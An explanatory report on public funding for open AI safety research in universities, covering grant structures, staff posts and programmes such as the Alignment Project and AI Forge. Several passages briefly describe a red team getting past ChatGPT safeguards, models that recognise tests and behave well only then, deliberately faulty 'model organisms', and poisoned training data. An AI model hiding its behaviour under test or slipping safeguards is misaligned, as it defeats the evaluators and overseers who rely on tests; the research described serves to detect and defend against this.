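# Public funding for open AI safety research and support staff in universities

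## What is proposed and how university research is paid for

AI safety research studies how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, failure or behaviour their makers did not intend. Some of the best-known work is done at frontier companies, which train the most capable general AI models. Some researchers and policy writers want governments to give universities grants to do this research openly, and to pay the salaries of the engineers, technicians and staff scientists it needs. They hope that public knowledge of AI risks would then depend less on what a few companies choose to study and publish.

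The two halves of the proposal have separate origins. The call for grants grew out of worry about AI itself. In October 2023 a group that included three Turing Award winners and a Nobel laureate asked companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research and development money on safety and ethical use, according to Insurance Journal's *Governments and Firms Should Spend More on AI Safety, Say Top Researchers* (2023). The group set this target for total spending but did not specify who should do the work. *How major governments can help with the most important century*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends funding alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what their makers intend) through the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of basic research outside medicine, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Together the two agencies spend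 over $10 billion a year.

The call for salaries comes from an older complaint about how universities staff their laboratories and has little to do with AI safety, so someone could accept either half of the combined proposal without the other. *Expanding Pathways for Career Research Scientists in Academia* (Thompson and Chapin, 2022) covers all of science and engineering. It proposes that the National Science Foundation pay for research software engineers, professional programmers who build and maintain software for research, with at least one for every three graduate students in the laboratories the foundation supports. It also suggests a trial of five- to seven-year grants for laboratories that a professor and an experienced career scientist run together.

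### Four terms

Red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weak points, is a good example of AI safety research. The red team at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT and got hacking tips from it in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute shares such findings with AI companies, which try to fix the problems.

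Open research is research whose papers, code, data and tools anyone can get, check and reuse. Suppose a university group writes a test of whether chatbots admit their own mistakes, then posts the questions, the scoring program and every answer the chatbots gave. A sceptic in another country can rerun the test on next year's models. Public funding doesn't guarantee this openness. In June 2026, US senator Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Budd, 2026). If the reports are right, taxpayers would be funding safety research that outsiders cannot read.

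Support staff are the research engineers, technicians, data managers and staff scientists who make research possible without leading it. A staff scientist is an experienced researcher in a long-term post who does research without running a laboratory or holding a professorship. In the chatbot test, support staff would include the engineer who repairs the scoring program whenever a company changes how outside software connects to its model.

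Independent capacity means having enough people, tools and access to study AI systems without the approval or money of their developers. A team at the University of Bristol that downloads an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters the developer has published) and runs it on Isambard-AI has independent capacity for that model. Isambard-AI is a public supercomputer at the university, and DSIT, the UK's technology department, lists its launch among the year's achievements. To test an unreleased model, the team would need the company to provide access. Klyman, Bao and colleagues (2024) judged in *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* that no university in the world could build a system on par with industry's, and that companies had over 1,000 times as much computing power as universities.

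### Who pays for a university laboratory

According to Thompson and Chapin's figures, universities carry out only 13% of American research and development but nearly half of the country's basic research. The money reaches a laboratory in layers, described below as they usually work in the United States. Other countries differ in the detail (British funders, for instance, calculate a project's full economic cost and cover a set share of it), but most also use fixed-term grants.

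The university pays most of a professor's salary from tuition fees, endowment income and, at public universities, state money. In computer science, that salary typically covers nine months, and the professor may charge some summer pay to grants. Medical schools often expect professors to raise far more of their own salaries.

Apart from a one-off sum for setting up the laboratory, the professor has to raise the money for almost everyone else who works there. The professor writes a proposal to a funder, which asks other scientists to rank it against competing proposals. A successful proposal brings a project grant, usually for three to five years. The professor uses the grant to pay PhD students, whose stipends and often tuition fees count as project costs, and postdocs, who have finished a doctorate and work on short contracts. Some students are supported by fellowships or teaching pay instead.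 People paid from the grant are on "soft money", which means their posts end when the grant does.

The end date is tolerable for students, who expect to leave with a degree after a few years, but harder to accept for a mid-career engineer with a mortgage.

On top of these direct costs, the funder pays indirect costs, or overhead, for buildings, administration and services such as electricity, accounting and network support, which no single project could sensibly buy for itself. In the United States, each university negotiates a rate with the federal government, and the funder pays that percentage on top of the direct costs the rules allow. Private foundations often pay a lower rate. The professor cannot simply use the overhead to hire another engineer, whichever rate applies.

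### One grant from award to expiry

In a hypothetical four-year grant of $1.8 million, with overhead at 50% of all direct costs, the university keeps $600,000 as overhead and the project gets $1.2 million, or $300,000 a year. Real rates vary, and American rules leave some costs out of the calculation. Each year, an engineer costs $150,000 with benefits, two PhD students cost $60,000 each, and $30,000 is left for the professor's summer pay, travel and computing.

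The university won't advertise the engineer's post until the award is certain, so the engineer starts in about the seventh month. By the end of the second year the project has working software, such as a system for running the same safety tests on many models, and the students are writing papers with it. In the third year other universities start using it and reporting bugs. The engineer is most useful then, because nobody else knows the code as well.

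The professor also has to apply for the next grant then, since review can take much of a year. Reviewers look for new ideas, so a proposal to maintain existing software for outside users is weak, even if there are many of them. If the application fails or the decision is late, the engineer starts the fourth year on a contract that is due to end. The six months before the engineer arrived left $75,000 unspent. If the funder agrees, the professor may be able to use that money to extend the post to month 54, but there is no salary after that.

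The university could pay for the post itself, and some universities keep bridge funds for gaps between grants. But a permanent post is a commitment of decades, and the income behind this one lasted four years. A company can offer the engineer more money and a permanent contract. A sensible engineer will start looking for another job well before the four years are up, so the project may also lose its final months of work. Thompson and Chapin describe the same problem with students: a promising project withers when the graduate student who wrote its code finishes the degree and leaves.

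Many professors never hire the engineer. In the invented budget, one engineer costs as much as two and a half students. Thompson and Chapin argue that the choice also hurts the application, because the National Science Foundation counts the training of students among the "broader impacts" on which it judges proposals, so a professor who asks for a scientist in place of two or three students can expect a worse score. They call this the "research scientist tax". The incentive is plausible, but they give no data on how reviewers scored such proposals, so its size is unknown.

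### Who does AI safety research now

Companies, government institutes, nonprofits and universities all do AI safety research, and no single measure covers them all. The natural measure for companies is the number of safety staff, but they don't release it. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a reprint of a Bloomberg column from March 2026, reports an estimate by Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or a little over 3% of their more than 11,000 employees.

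The estimates could be too high or too low. Glass.ai counted broadly, including safety fellows on temporary contracts and people in bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. But OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low. Anthropic said the figure of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" the number, because safety work is spread across its teams. None of the three companies gave an alternative figure. A few hundred people is a fair reading, though a company engineer who spends half the week on safety may not be counted.

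The best-known government institute, the UK's AI Security Institute, is smaller than that, with roughly 100 staff in May 2026, according to The Star. DSIT says it has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. In February 2026 the institute announced funding for 60 alignment projects elsewhere, and in October the British government said it would invest an additional £120 million in the institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Its American counterpart, CAISI, has a far smaller operational budget of $15 million, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

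Nonprofits such as METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, which test models or study ways of controlling them, tend to have roughly ten to a few dozen staff. University groups are smaller, often one professor with up to about ten students and postdocs, but they are numerous. Many of their members would say they work on machine learning or computer security, so lists of AI safety organisations miss them.

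Papers are a better measure for universities. The widest count comes from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, which uses a machine learning model to pick out safety articles from a large database of scholarly work. Its *AI safety* page counts 11,829 articles with an American author from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. China follows with 6,772, and its output grew 365% over the period, compared with 66% for the United States.

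Universities and public research bodies fill eight of the top ten places in the observatory's ranking of organisations. Carnegie Mellon University leads with 646 articles, and Tsinghua University in Beijing has 588. The leading company, which appears to be Google, has 363, and Microsoft has 326. Company papers are cited more on average, with about 200 citations each for Google and 100 for Microsoft, compared with 90 for Carnegie Mellon, the highest average among the universities in the top ten. A count of papers also leaves out research that companies don't publish.

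AI safety is still a small share of AI research. The often-quoted figure of 2% comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory's first count, which Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) reported in April. That count is now out of date, as its country figures stopped at 2021. (Semafor also noted that the observatory's parent centre had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work.) The observatory's next update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, extended the data to the end of 2023 and again found about 2%. The share in the newest data can only be estimated roughly. The observatory's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* gives nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine and calls them roughly 10% of all AI research in English. That implies about two million AI articles in total, of which safety makes up a little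 under 3%. Both inputs are too rounded to show that the share has risen.

These totals also rest on a very broad definition. The observatory says it tried to include everything close to AI safety and security, and that its model sometimes flags articles it shouldn't. At the three main machine learning conferences, papers on safety in a narrower sense have numbered only in the low thousands since 2019, although their share has risen steeply since 2023. Whether the university side of the field is large or small therefore depends on whether it includes topics such as bias in hiring software.

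### How to tell whether a grant made a difference

Public funding would expand AI safety research in universities only if it led to research that would not have happened otherwise, an effect called additionality. Comparing applicants who won grants with those who didn't won't show whether it did, because funders pick strong applicants, who would probably have published more anyway.

A natural experiment is an event that changes conditions for some people but not for similar others, such as a budget cut to one research field but not a neighbouring one. If the two fields followed similar trends before the cut, the gap that opens between them afterwards is an estimate of the funding's effect.

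The other method uses the funder's ranking. If a panel scores 200 proposals and the money runs out after the 40th, the applicants in 40th and 41st place are nearly equal in quality, but only one gets a grant. Comparing many such narrow winners and losers some years later isolates the effect of the grant, though only for applicants close to the cutoff.

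## What governments fund now

Britain and the United States pay universities to do AI safety research, and Canada and Australia contribute to one of the British programmes. Nearly all of this money goes to projects that last between a few months and four years. Universities can use some of the grants to employ an engineer until the project ends, but none of the main programmes funds lasting support posts.

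### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research, and leads the coalition of public, corporate and charitable funders behind it. The fund opened in July 2025 with £15 million, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*, and had £27 million by February 2026. Canada's AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services backed it from the start, and Australia's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the new total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

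Universities, nonprofits and companies in any country could apply to the Alignment Project. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a set of answers to applicants, the AI Security Institute said that a lead applicant needed an employment contract with the organisation receiving the grant. Most PhD students therefore could not lead a project, but they could work on one. Researchers without an employer could also apply, and the institute would usually find an organisation to handle the money.

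Applicants first sent a short expression of interest. Research sponsors at the institute judged it on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity, and a proposal had to pass on all five. Each shortlisted team then had about three weeks to improve its proposal with a sponsor's help. A separate panel reviewed the full version. It excluded the sponsors because they might favour proposals they had helped to shape. A selection board then made the decision. Some funders in the coalition could add their own scoring methods.

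The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. About one application in 13 succeeded, but more than half of the shortlisted ones did. The institute therefore rejected most applications based on the short form, and it planned to give those results about a week after the deadline.

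Evaluators could later compare the funded teams with the 41 shortlisted teams that weren't funded to estimate what the fund achieved that would not have happened without it. The comparison would be imperfect if the panel chose the stronger proposals.

One of the 60 awards went to LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. The AI Security Institute says it considers conflicts of interest from the first stage of review. Its rules give the final decision to the selection board and don't specify what part, if any, the advisory board plays in choosing projects.

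Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, with larger sums possible. The average is £450,000, based on £27 million across 60 projects. The institute recommended that projects in general last six to 24 months. For projects it funds directly, it recommended four to six months, but not as a strict limit.

Under the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, universities can charge the payroll costs of anyone who works directly on a funded project, including engineers and other support staff. The fund covers all eligible costs, whereas British research funders normally cover only a share. But the university must record the time each person spends on the project, which is awkward for an engineer who helps five research groups in a week. It can't charge for training, because the institute expects teams to have the necessary skills already, or for equipment meant mainly for use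 after the project. Spending on software licences must be in proportion to a project of four to six months.

Hiring is a bigger difficulty. The institute expected projects to begin about two weeks after the funding agreement was signed, and an applicant at its August 2025 webinar objected that this left no time to recruit. The institute replied that applicants could build recruitment into their timetables. That is reasonable for a two-year project, but if hiring takes six months, an engineer recruited for a six-month project would start as the funding ends. Short grants therefore favour groups that already have staff.

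The fund doesn't guarantee open research either. The institute decides on any publication restrictions case by case, depending on the funder and the type of project, and tells applicants to check with the funder before releasing results. Researchers own what they produce, but the Alignment Project gets a free worldwide licence to use it and can pass that licence on to others. The required output can be a paper, code, a prototype or a service. Each team must also send the funders a final report.

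The projects range well beyond computer science. The economists Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are studying how to design rules and incentives around AI systems, including what a system should remember or deliberately forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. An ordinary optimiser can produce a good model, but which of many possible models it will produce is hard to predict. Silverstein had already helped develop an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, and the grant will pay for a test at larger scale. The test should show, among other things, whether the greater predictability makes it easier to steer a model towards safe behaviour.

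Projects of the recommended length that began in early 2026 would finish between mid-2026 and early 2028, so it is too soon to judge the fund by its results.

### One award: five researchers in Tübingen

A grant to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, an AI research institute in Germany, funds one of the larger teams. It fully supports five researchers for two years, according to the ELLIS Institute (2026). Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping lead the work, and all three are also affiliated with the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and the Tübingen AI Center.

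This research is about test awareness, a model's ability to detect that someone is testing it. A model that recognises a test might refuse a dangerous request during the test but comply with it after release. The test would then give false reassurance, and a higher score could mean the model had become better at spotting tests.

The team plans to release four kinds of tools, including benchmarks, probes and steering code. The benchmarks will measure the problem across models. The probes are small programs that check a model's internal activity for a sign that it is treating a conversation as a test. The steering code changes that activity while the model runs. If a researcher suppresses the sign and the model starts to misbehave, its earlier good behaviour probably depended on recognising the test.

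The team will also publish recipes for training "model organisms", which are models with a deliberate fault. A researcher might train one to behave well only when it detects a test, then check whether a probe finds the fault. The researcher can compare the probe's result with a known right answer, which an ordinary commercial model can't provide. A probe that finds a planted fault might still miss one that arose naturally in training, so success with model organisms would be encouraging but only partial evidence that the probe works.

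The ELLIS Institute has promised to make the results open source, although the Alignment Project's general rules would have let the funders agree to less openness. If the award stayed within the fund's usual £1 million ceiling, it comes to at most £100,000 per researcher per year, including overhead and computing.

Two of the three leaders had joined the institute only in September and October 2025. New groups have few staff and little software, so the grant may well have led to hiring that would otherwise have come later or not at all. But new group leaders often have start-up money too, so the announcement isn't enough to establish this. It also doesn't specify how many of the five posts are for scientists and how many for engineers. The grant doesn't cover upkeep of the tools after the two years.

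### Smaller grants from the AI Security Institute

The institute's first grant scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, covered safety much more broadly. It paid for research on protecting hospitals, financial markets, transport and other systems that people are starting to run with AI. It made 20 awards of up to £200,000 each, for a total of at most £4 million.

Universities, businesses and nonprofits in Britain and abroad sent in more than 300 applications. Two parts of UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public research funder, led the assessment. According to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, more than 150 outside reviewers narrowed the applications to 82, an expert panel ranked those on merit and potential impact, and the institute made the final choice. About one in 15 applications succeeded, a rate similar to the Alignment Project's.

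Universities take part in 17 of the 20 projects. The other three awards went to the Alan Turing Institute, the health technology company Newtons Tree, and a partnership led by the research centre of Britain's workplace safety regulator. Among the university projects, an Oxford team is testing AI agents that operate a computer, and Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham is working out how organisations should investigate AI accidents and learn from them. Gina Neff at Queen Mary University of London leads a project on AI risks in the workplace.

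The institute expected useful findings within 12 months. A grant of that size could pay an engineer for a year, but after university overhead it would leave little for anyone else. Projects such as Macrae's may need few engineers anyway. The case for support staff is much stronger in research that produces software for others to use.

In March 2025 the AI Security Institute also opened a Challenge Fund for universities and nonprofits, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000. It asked for proposals on four problems in AI security, including the misuse of AI and attempts to bypass a system's safeguards. Applicants had to propose research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to the institute's *Grants*. Applicants have an incentive to say their research meets this condition, and the institute can't easily check whether it does.

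### The missing second round

Ministers announced the first Alignment Project awards in February 2026 and said a second round would open that summer, but it did not. Applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely to run in 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. The institute gives no reason for the change, but it expects to offer other academic grants.

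The government that succeeded Keir Starmer's has since promised more money for AI security. The package set out in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes the extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the trade association techUK, puts the whole package at more than £700 million, including over £415 million for security. The largest security item is £165 million for a biosecurity initiative, including a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats. Another £130 million will go to a national cyber shield and a centre for finding software vulnerabilities.

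None of the main items techUK lists is a grant scheme for AI safety research in universities. The institute's £120 million is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project. The institute could spend part of it on such a scheme, but it could also spend the money on its own staff, computing and tests, so the size of the increase is a poor guide to how much universities will get.

### Safeguarded AI

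The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that funds risky research. Through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, it funds attempts to replace some testing of AI systems with mathematical proof. A proof could show that a system behaves safely in every case the mathematics describes, not just in the cases someone tested.

The method needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings, and a specification of what counts as safe. For an AI system that controls a power grid, the world model would describe how electricity flows and how equipment can fail, and the specification might be that no line may overheat. The AI system would need a proof certificate, which is an argument that a simple program can check, showing that the system meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the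 world model, so a kind of failure that nobody included could still cause a blackout.

According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the programme funds separate teams for theory, a software platform, integration with society, and applications. The theory teams are designing languages in which people, and later AI systems, can write world models and specifications. Their members work at universities including Oxford, Bristol, York and Edinburgh, and in Pisa and Tallinn. ARIA has also funded nonprofits and independent researchers. Several theory projects have closed, including ones at Edinburgh and University College London, while others are still active.

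ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme now focuses on using fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical systems, and ARIA has an open call for cybersecurity work. The programme is unusual among those described here because shared software is one of its main goals. Theorists can publish a new language in a paper, but nobody can use it to check a certificate until someone builds a working platform. ARIA funds that work through project teams, which supports research engineering but doesn't create permanent engineering posts in universities.

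### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

The National Science Foundation opened the main American grant programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, in February 2023. It planned to spend $20 million over two years and make about nine awards a year. The programme's philanthropic partners were Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the foundation for the programme, a quarter of the planned total.

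American universities and nonprofit research organisations could apply for up to $800,000 over three years, or up to $1.5 million over four. These grants are long compared with those from the British schemes. If hiring an engineer took six months, there would still be at least two and a half years of work for them to do. The foundation aimed to decide within six months, usually after three to ten outside experts had reviewed each proposal.

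The National Science Foundation's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) let philanthropic partners watch the reviews and read reports from the winning projects, but the foundation made the decisions. It also barred the partners' employees from taking part in any proposal. These terms separate paying for research from choosing it more clearly than the Alignment Project's do, since some of that project's funders can apply their own scoring.

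The foundation wanted evidence that a system would stay safe in conditions it hadn't encountered before. Each applicant had to define safety precisely, state the conditions under which the system would be safe, and explain how to check the claim. The foundation turned away projects that would improve safety only as a side effect of better general performance. That rule helps ensure that the money pays for new work, because a professor could otherwise relabel an ordinary machine learning project as safety research and carry on as before. The foundation also excluded research on defending systems against attackers, which others would count as an important part of AI safety.

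The first round funded 11 projects with $10.9 million, according to the National Science Foundation's *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies*. Many concerned machines that act in the physical world. Researchers at the University of Virginia planned to generate rare but realistic traffic situations that make self-driving software fail, then use the failures to improve it. Virginia Tech and the University of California, Berkeley worked on power systems. Harvard's project, the only one whose summary named ChatGPT, sought mathematical guarantees that such systems won't stray from their intended behaviour.

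Almost all of this $10.9 million counts as AI safety funding under a broad definition, but little of it pays for the study of frontier models.

Winners had to file annual reports, have a plan for managing and sharing their data, and write a plain account of their results for the National Science Foundation to post online exactly as submitted. The programme used the foundation's ordinary grants, whose standard budget form has a line for technicians and programmers, so a professor could include an engineer. But the call offered nothing extra for doing so. In it, the foundation told applicants to expect annual meetings and encouraged students and postdocs to attend, but did not mention engineers.

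The programme's last deadline was in January 2024, and the foundation has since archived the call.

The National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology jointly fund TRAILS, the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society, which the University of Maryland leads with several other universities. An institute of this kind brings many researchers together under one award, which makes it easier for projects to share an engineer, though the engineer's job still depends on temporary grant funding.

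### AI Forge

AI Forge is a newer American programme with a narrower purpose. DARPA and the National Science Foundation developed it with CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to make AI dependable enough for national security. It covers interpretability (working out why a model does what it does), control (keeping a model within the limits people set) and robustness against deliberate attack, which Safe Learning-Enabled Systems left out.

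DARPA's guide for applicants, *AI Forge*, describes five challenges in each field. One concerns sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an AI agent can do. Checking every action in advance would make the agent too slow, so DARPA suggests requiring approval only for high-stakes actions and checking the rest afterwards. Another concerns poisoned training data. A handful of manipulated files can give a model a hidden weakness, and nobody can inspect all of a training set taken from the internet. DARPA therefore wants methods that limit how much any suspect part of the data can influence the finished model.

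A third challenge overlaps with the Tübingen project. DARPA wants tests that predict how an agent will behave in real use, and warns that capable agents can learn to recognise a test environment. Having two governments fund work on the same problem may be useful, because if the Tübingen team publishes its tools as planned, American teams could try them on agents doing very different jobs.

DARPA justifies the programme by saying that companies neglect these problems because they have no immediate commercial payoff. Yet eight leading frontier AI companies helped choose the problems at a workshop in January 2026, along with AI chiefs from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies and other officials. DARPA mentions no university researchers at the workshop, although many of the nearly 130 responses to a separate request for information came from universities.

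Involving the companies makes sense because their engineers know which problems appear in the newest systems, and because DARPA hopes that successful research will persuade the companies to invest in the same areas. But a company might also prefer research that makes its products easier to sell to the military over research that could show they are unsafe. The 15 challenges include both kinds, such as producing better evidence of reliability, which would help to sell a system, and developing a good method of tracing failures to their causes, which could embarrass its maker.

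The companies may keep some influence after this stage. DARPA says a forum of company, university and government members will find, fund and manage the projects, and a nonprofit will handle the administration. Universities will lead the research. DARPA advertises the programme to frontier companies as a way to draw on university talent and help shape how people verify future AI systems.

Researchers will also get access to frontier models and large computers. This could remove one of the main obstacles to university work, but it makes researchers dependent on the partners who provide the access. DARPA will revise the challenges every six months, which keeps them current in a fast-moving field, though a university may take six months to fill one post.

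### Canada and Australia

Canada funds AI safety research at home and through the British Alignment Project. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, runs the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme, which supports academic teams in Canada. Both bodies also back the Alignment Project, and Davidson (2025) reported in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* that CIFAR had advertised the project's first call to researchers. Australia's AI Safety Institute joined the project's coalition in 2026.

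A small institute that joins another country's fund doesn't have to recruit reviewers or write its own rules, but it has less control over the result. Applications came from 42 countries, and the first 60 awards went to eight of them.

### The programmes side by side

The programmes differ most in who may apply and how long the funding lasts. Their support for staff is similar. Engineers and technicians can be part of a project, but no programme has separate funding for their posts.

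| Programme | Main backers | Who can apply or has received money | Size and length | Separate money for support posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | British, Canadian and Australian public bodies, companies, philanthropies | Universities, nonprofits and companies worldwide | £50,000 to £1 million; usually 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 if the AI Security Institute pays directly | No, but staff pay is an eligible project cost |
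| Systemic Safety Grants | British government | Universities, businesses and nonprofits, in Britain and abroad | Up to £200,000; first findings expected within 12 months | No |
| Challenge Fund | British government | Universities and nonprofits worldwide | £50,000 to £200,000 | No |
| Safeguarded AI | ARIA | Universities, nonprofits and independent researchers | £59 million for the whole programme | No, but it pays a team to build a shared software platform |
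| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (archived) | National Science Foundation, Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures | American universities and nonprofits | Up to $800,000 over three years, or $1.5 million over four | No, but a project budget can include technicians and programmers |
| AI Forge | DARPA, National Science Foundation | University-led teams | Short projects on 15 set challenges | No |

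## The case for publicly funded open research in universities

Calls for public funding predate the programmes that now provide it. Bill Hibbard wrote in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that the most important source of funding and research on keeping AI from harming people was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which relied mostly on donations. Hibbard funded his own research from his pension. He called public funding the "obvious next step" once people understood the dangers.

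The most prominent supporters today are Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, who called for the one-third spending target in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023). They wrote that the open problems in AI safety "cannot be addressed by simply using more computing power to train bigger models", and they want public funders as well as companies to pay for the research, though they don't single out universities. Klyman and colleagues at Stanford argue for universities in particular because academic research is "driven not by profit but by the pursuit of scientific knowledge", but they are writing about AI research in general. OpenAI has endorsed one part of the case, as described below.

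The full case for open safety research in universities therefore has to be pieced together from several authors' writings. Many of them work at universities and would gain from public funding, so their premises deserve more attention than their reputations.

### Companies can't keep the whole benefit

Economists' usual reason for public research funding dates from around 1960, when Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow both worked on it at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank. Nelson published his version in 1959. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave three reasons why private firms do too little research:

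- Research is risky, and firms can't insure against failure, because an insured inventor has less reason to succeed.
- Other people can copy the results cheaply.
- A discovery costs the same to make however many people use it. Society gains most if everyone can use it free, but then the discoverer earns nothing.

Arrow's example was the discovery that a metal resists high heat. Everyone who uses the metal at high heat benefits, and so does the next researcher who tests similar metals, but the discoverer can't charge them all. Arrow expected underinvestment to be greatest in basic research, because its only use is as an input to more research.

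Applied to AI safety, the argument goes like this:

1. A good safety result, such as a reliable way to tell when a model is lying, would benefit every developer and the public.
2. The company that paid for it would get only part of that benefit. Rivals could copy the result, and bystanders don't pay a company for making them safer.
3. Companies fund research only when they expect their own return to cover the cost.
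4. So companies do less safety research than society needs, and governments should pay for more of it and have the results published.

If a lie detector cost $10 million to develop and saved each of four companies $4 million, it would be worth $16 million to them together, but none of them would build it alone. The San Francisco Fed's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) describes how such spillovers to other firms raise society's return on research without raising the return to the firm that does it.

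One objection is that frontier companies already publish safety research. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, found 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Their explanation is that some safety research pays for itself by improving a company's reputation, helping it comply with regulation or making its products more useful. Of the 80 papers, 31 were about training models with human feedback, a technique that began as safety research and also made chatbots much more helpful. Publishing good papers can also attract engineers the company wants to hire.

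This record is consistent with a modest version of the argument, that companies do plenty of the safety research that benefits them and less of the rest. It doesn't prove that version, because Delaney and colleagues left the values of staff and executives out of their analysis, and some companies may fund safety research simply because their leaders care about it.

Companies can also pool their money. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes a joint fund for independent research that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have backed since October 2023. The fund has a little over $10 million, some of it from philanthropists, which is a small sum for four of the richest developers in the world. Even if the companies gave generously, they would have little reason to consider the benefit to people who aren't their customers.

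A broader objection is that firms do a great deal of research despite Arrow's argument. The forum post *R&D is a Huge Externality* puts annual research and development spending at $463 billion private and $138 billion public. Nelson saw private research as a reason for more public funding. A firm stops when the next project would no longer pay for itself. If that project would still benefit society by more than it costs, somebody should fund it, provided a public laboratory can do the work as cheaply as a private one. That condition is hard to meet in AI, where a university may need far longer than a company to run the same experiment.

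The claim that most needs evidence is that companies leave valuable safety research undone and that public money would add to their work. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Academies' report on government support for computing research, emphasises that open research complements companies' applied work and helps guide it. If that is also true of AI safety, public grants could lead companies to do more safety research themselves.

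The argument also applies only to research that others can use. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, which revisits his 1959 paper, Nelson still wanted basic results in the public domain but conceded that people have patented some of them. A government that wants open results therefore has to make openness a condition of its grants.

Nothing in this reasoning requires a university. Arrow himself suggested contracts with individual researchers, and institutes that industry, government and philanthropists would finance.

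### The maker shouldn't be the only tester

A company that sells an AI model can lose money if the model fails a safety test. Customers and regulators can't check the company's test results unless somebody else has the skill, tools and access to reproduce them. If developers employ or pay everyone who can repeat the test, a misleading claim may go unchallenged. Supporters conclude that the public should pay for testers who don't need a developer's approval.

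Delaney and colleagues warn that a company might design a test that looks rigorous but is fairly easy to pass. Hiring an outside firm only partly solves the problem, because developers may prefer firms with easier tests, as has sometimes happened with financial auditors. Delaney and colleagues therefore think governments and philanthropists should consider funding research on safety tests regardless of how much of it companies already do. The scrutiny argument, unlike Arrow's, would still apply if companies spent billions on testing.

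Companies also have good reasons to design their own tests. Their engineers know technical details that outsiders can't see, and a test that fits how a company already works is more likely to be used.

Better methods would help anyone who tests AI models. Bengio and colleagues note that current tests can sometimes reveal a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out. A model that fails to write malicious code in one test might succeed with slightly different instructions or a little extra training. A second team with different ideas about what to try might find what the first team missed.

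Bengio and colleagues want regulators to require developers to give outside auditors on-site access from the start of a model's development. The auditors could inspect the model's internal workings and fine-tune it, which means training it further to see what it can be made to do. A research grant can't give a university team the right to that access, and without that right the team can test released models but has to ask permission for anything else.

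Government institutes can do independent tests too, and the UK's AI Security Institute already does. But university researchers have the advantage that they can usually publish without asking a minister. That could matter, given the reports Senator Budd raised in June that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

But universities aren't automatically independent of companies. Companies help pay for the Alignment Project, for example, though OpenAI says its contribution doesn't influence which projects get funded. An outside administrator, the Meridian Institute, originally ran the companies' AI Safety Fund. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, has run the fund since.

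One premise of the case for public funding is that a developer's money or employment changes what researchers find or are willing to report. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a charitable fund, suggests in *The case for independent AI safety funding* that outside researchers "may be more comfortable voicing dissent with lab orthodoxy". That is plausible, but the fund offers no data, and it was asking for donations at the time. Medicine and tobacco research provide much better evidence.

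### Ideas that don't suit a company's plans

OpenAI explained its contribution to the Alignment Project in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. It said that frontier companies are uniquely placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. But it also said that "in many kinds of useful inquiry, labs do not retain a comparative advantage", and it wants outsiders to pursue theoretical and exploratory ideas that may not match any one organisation's plans. It thinks "uncorrelated" research will be especially important if today's main methods stop working as models improve.

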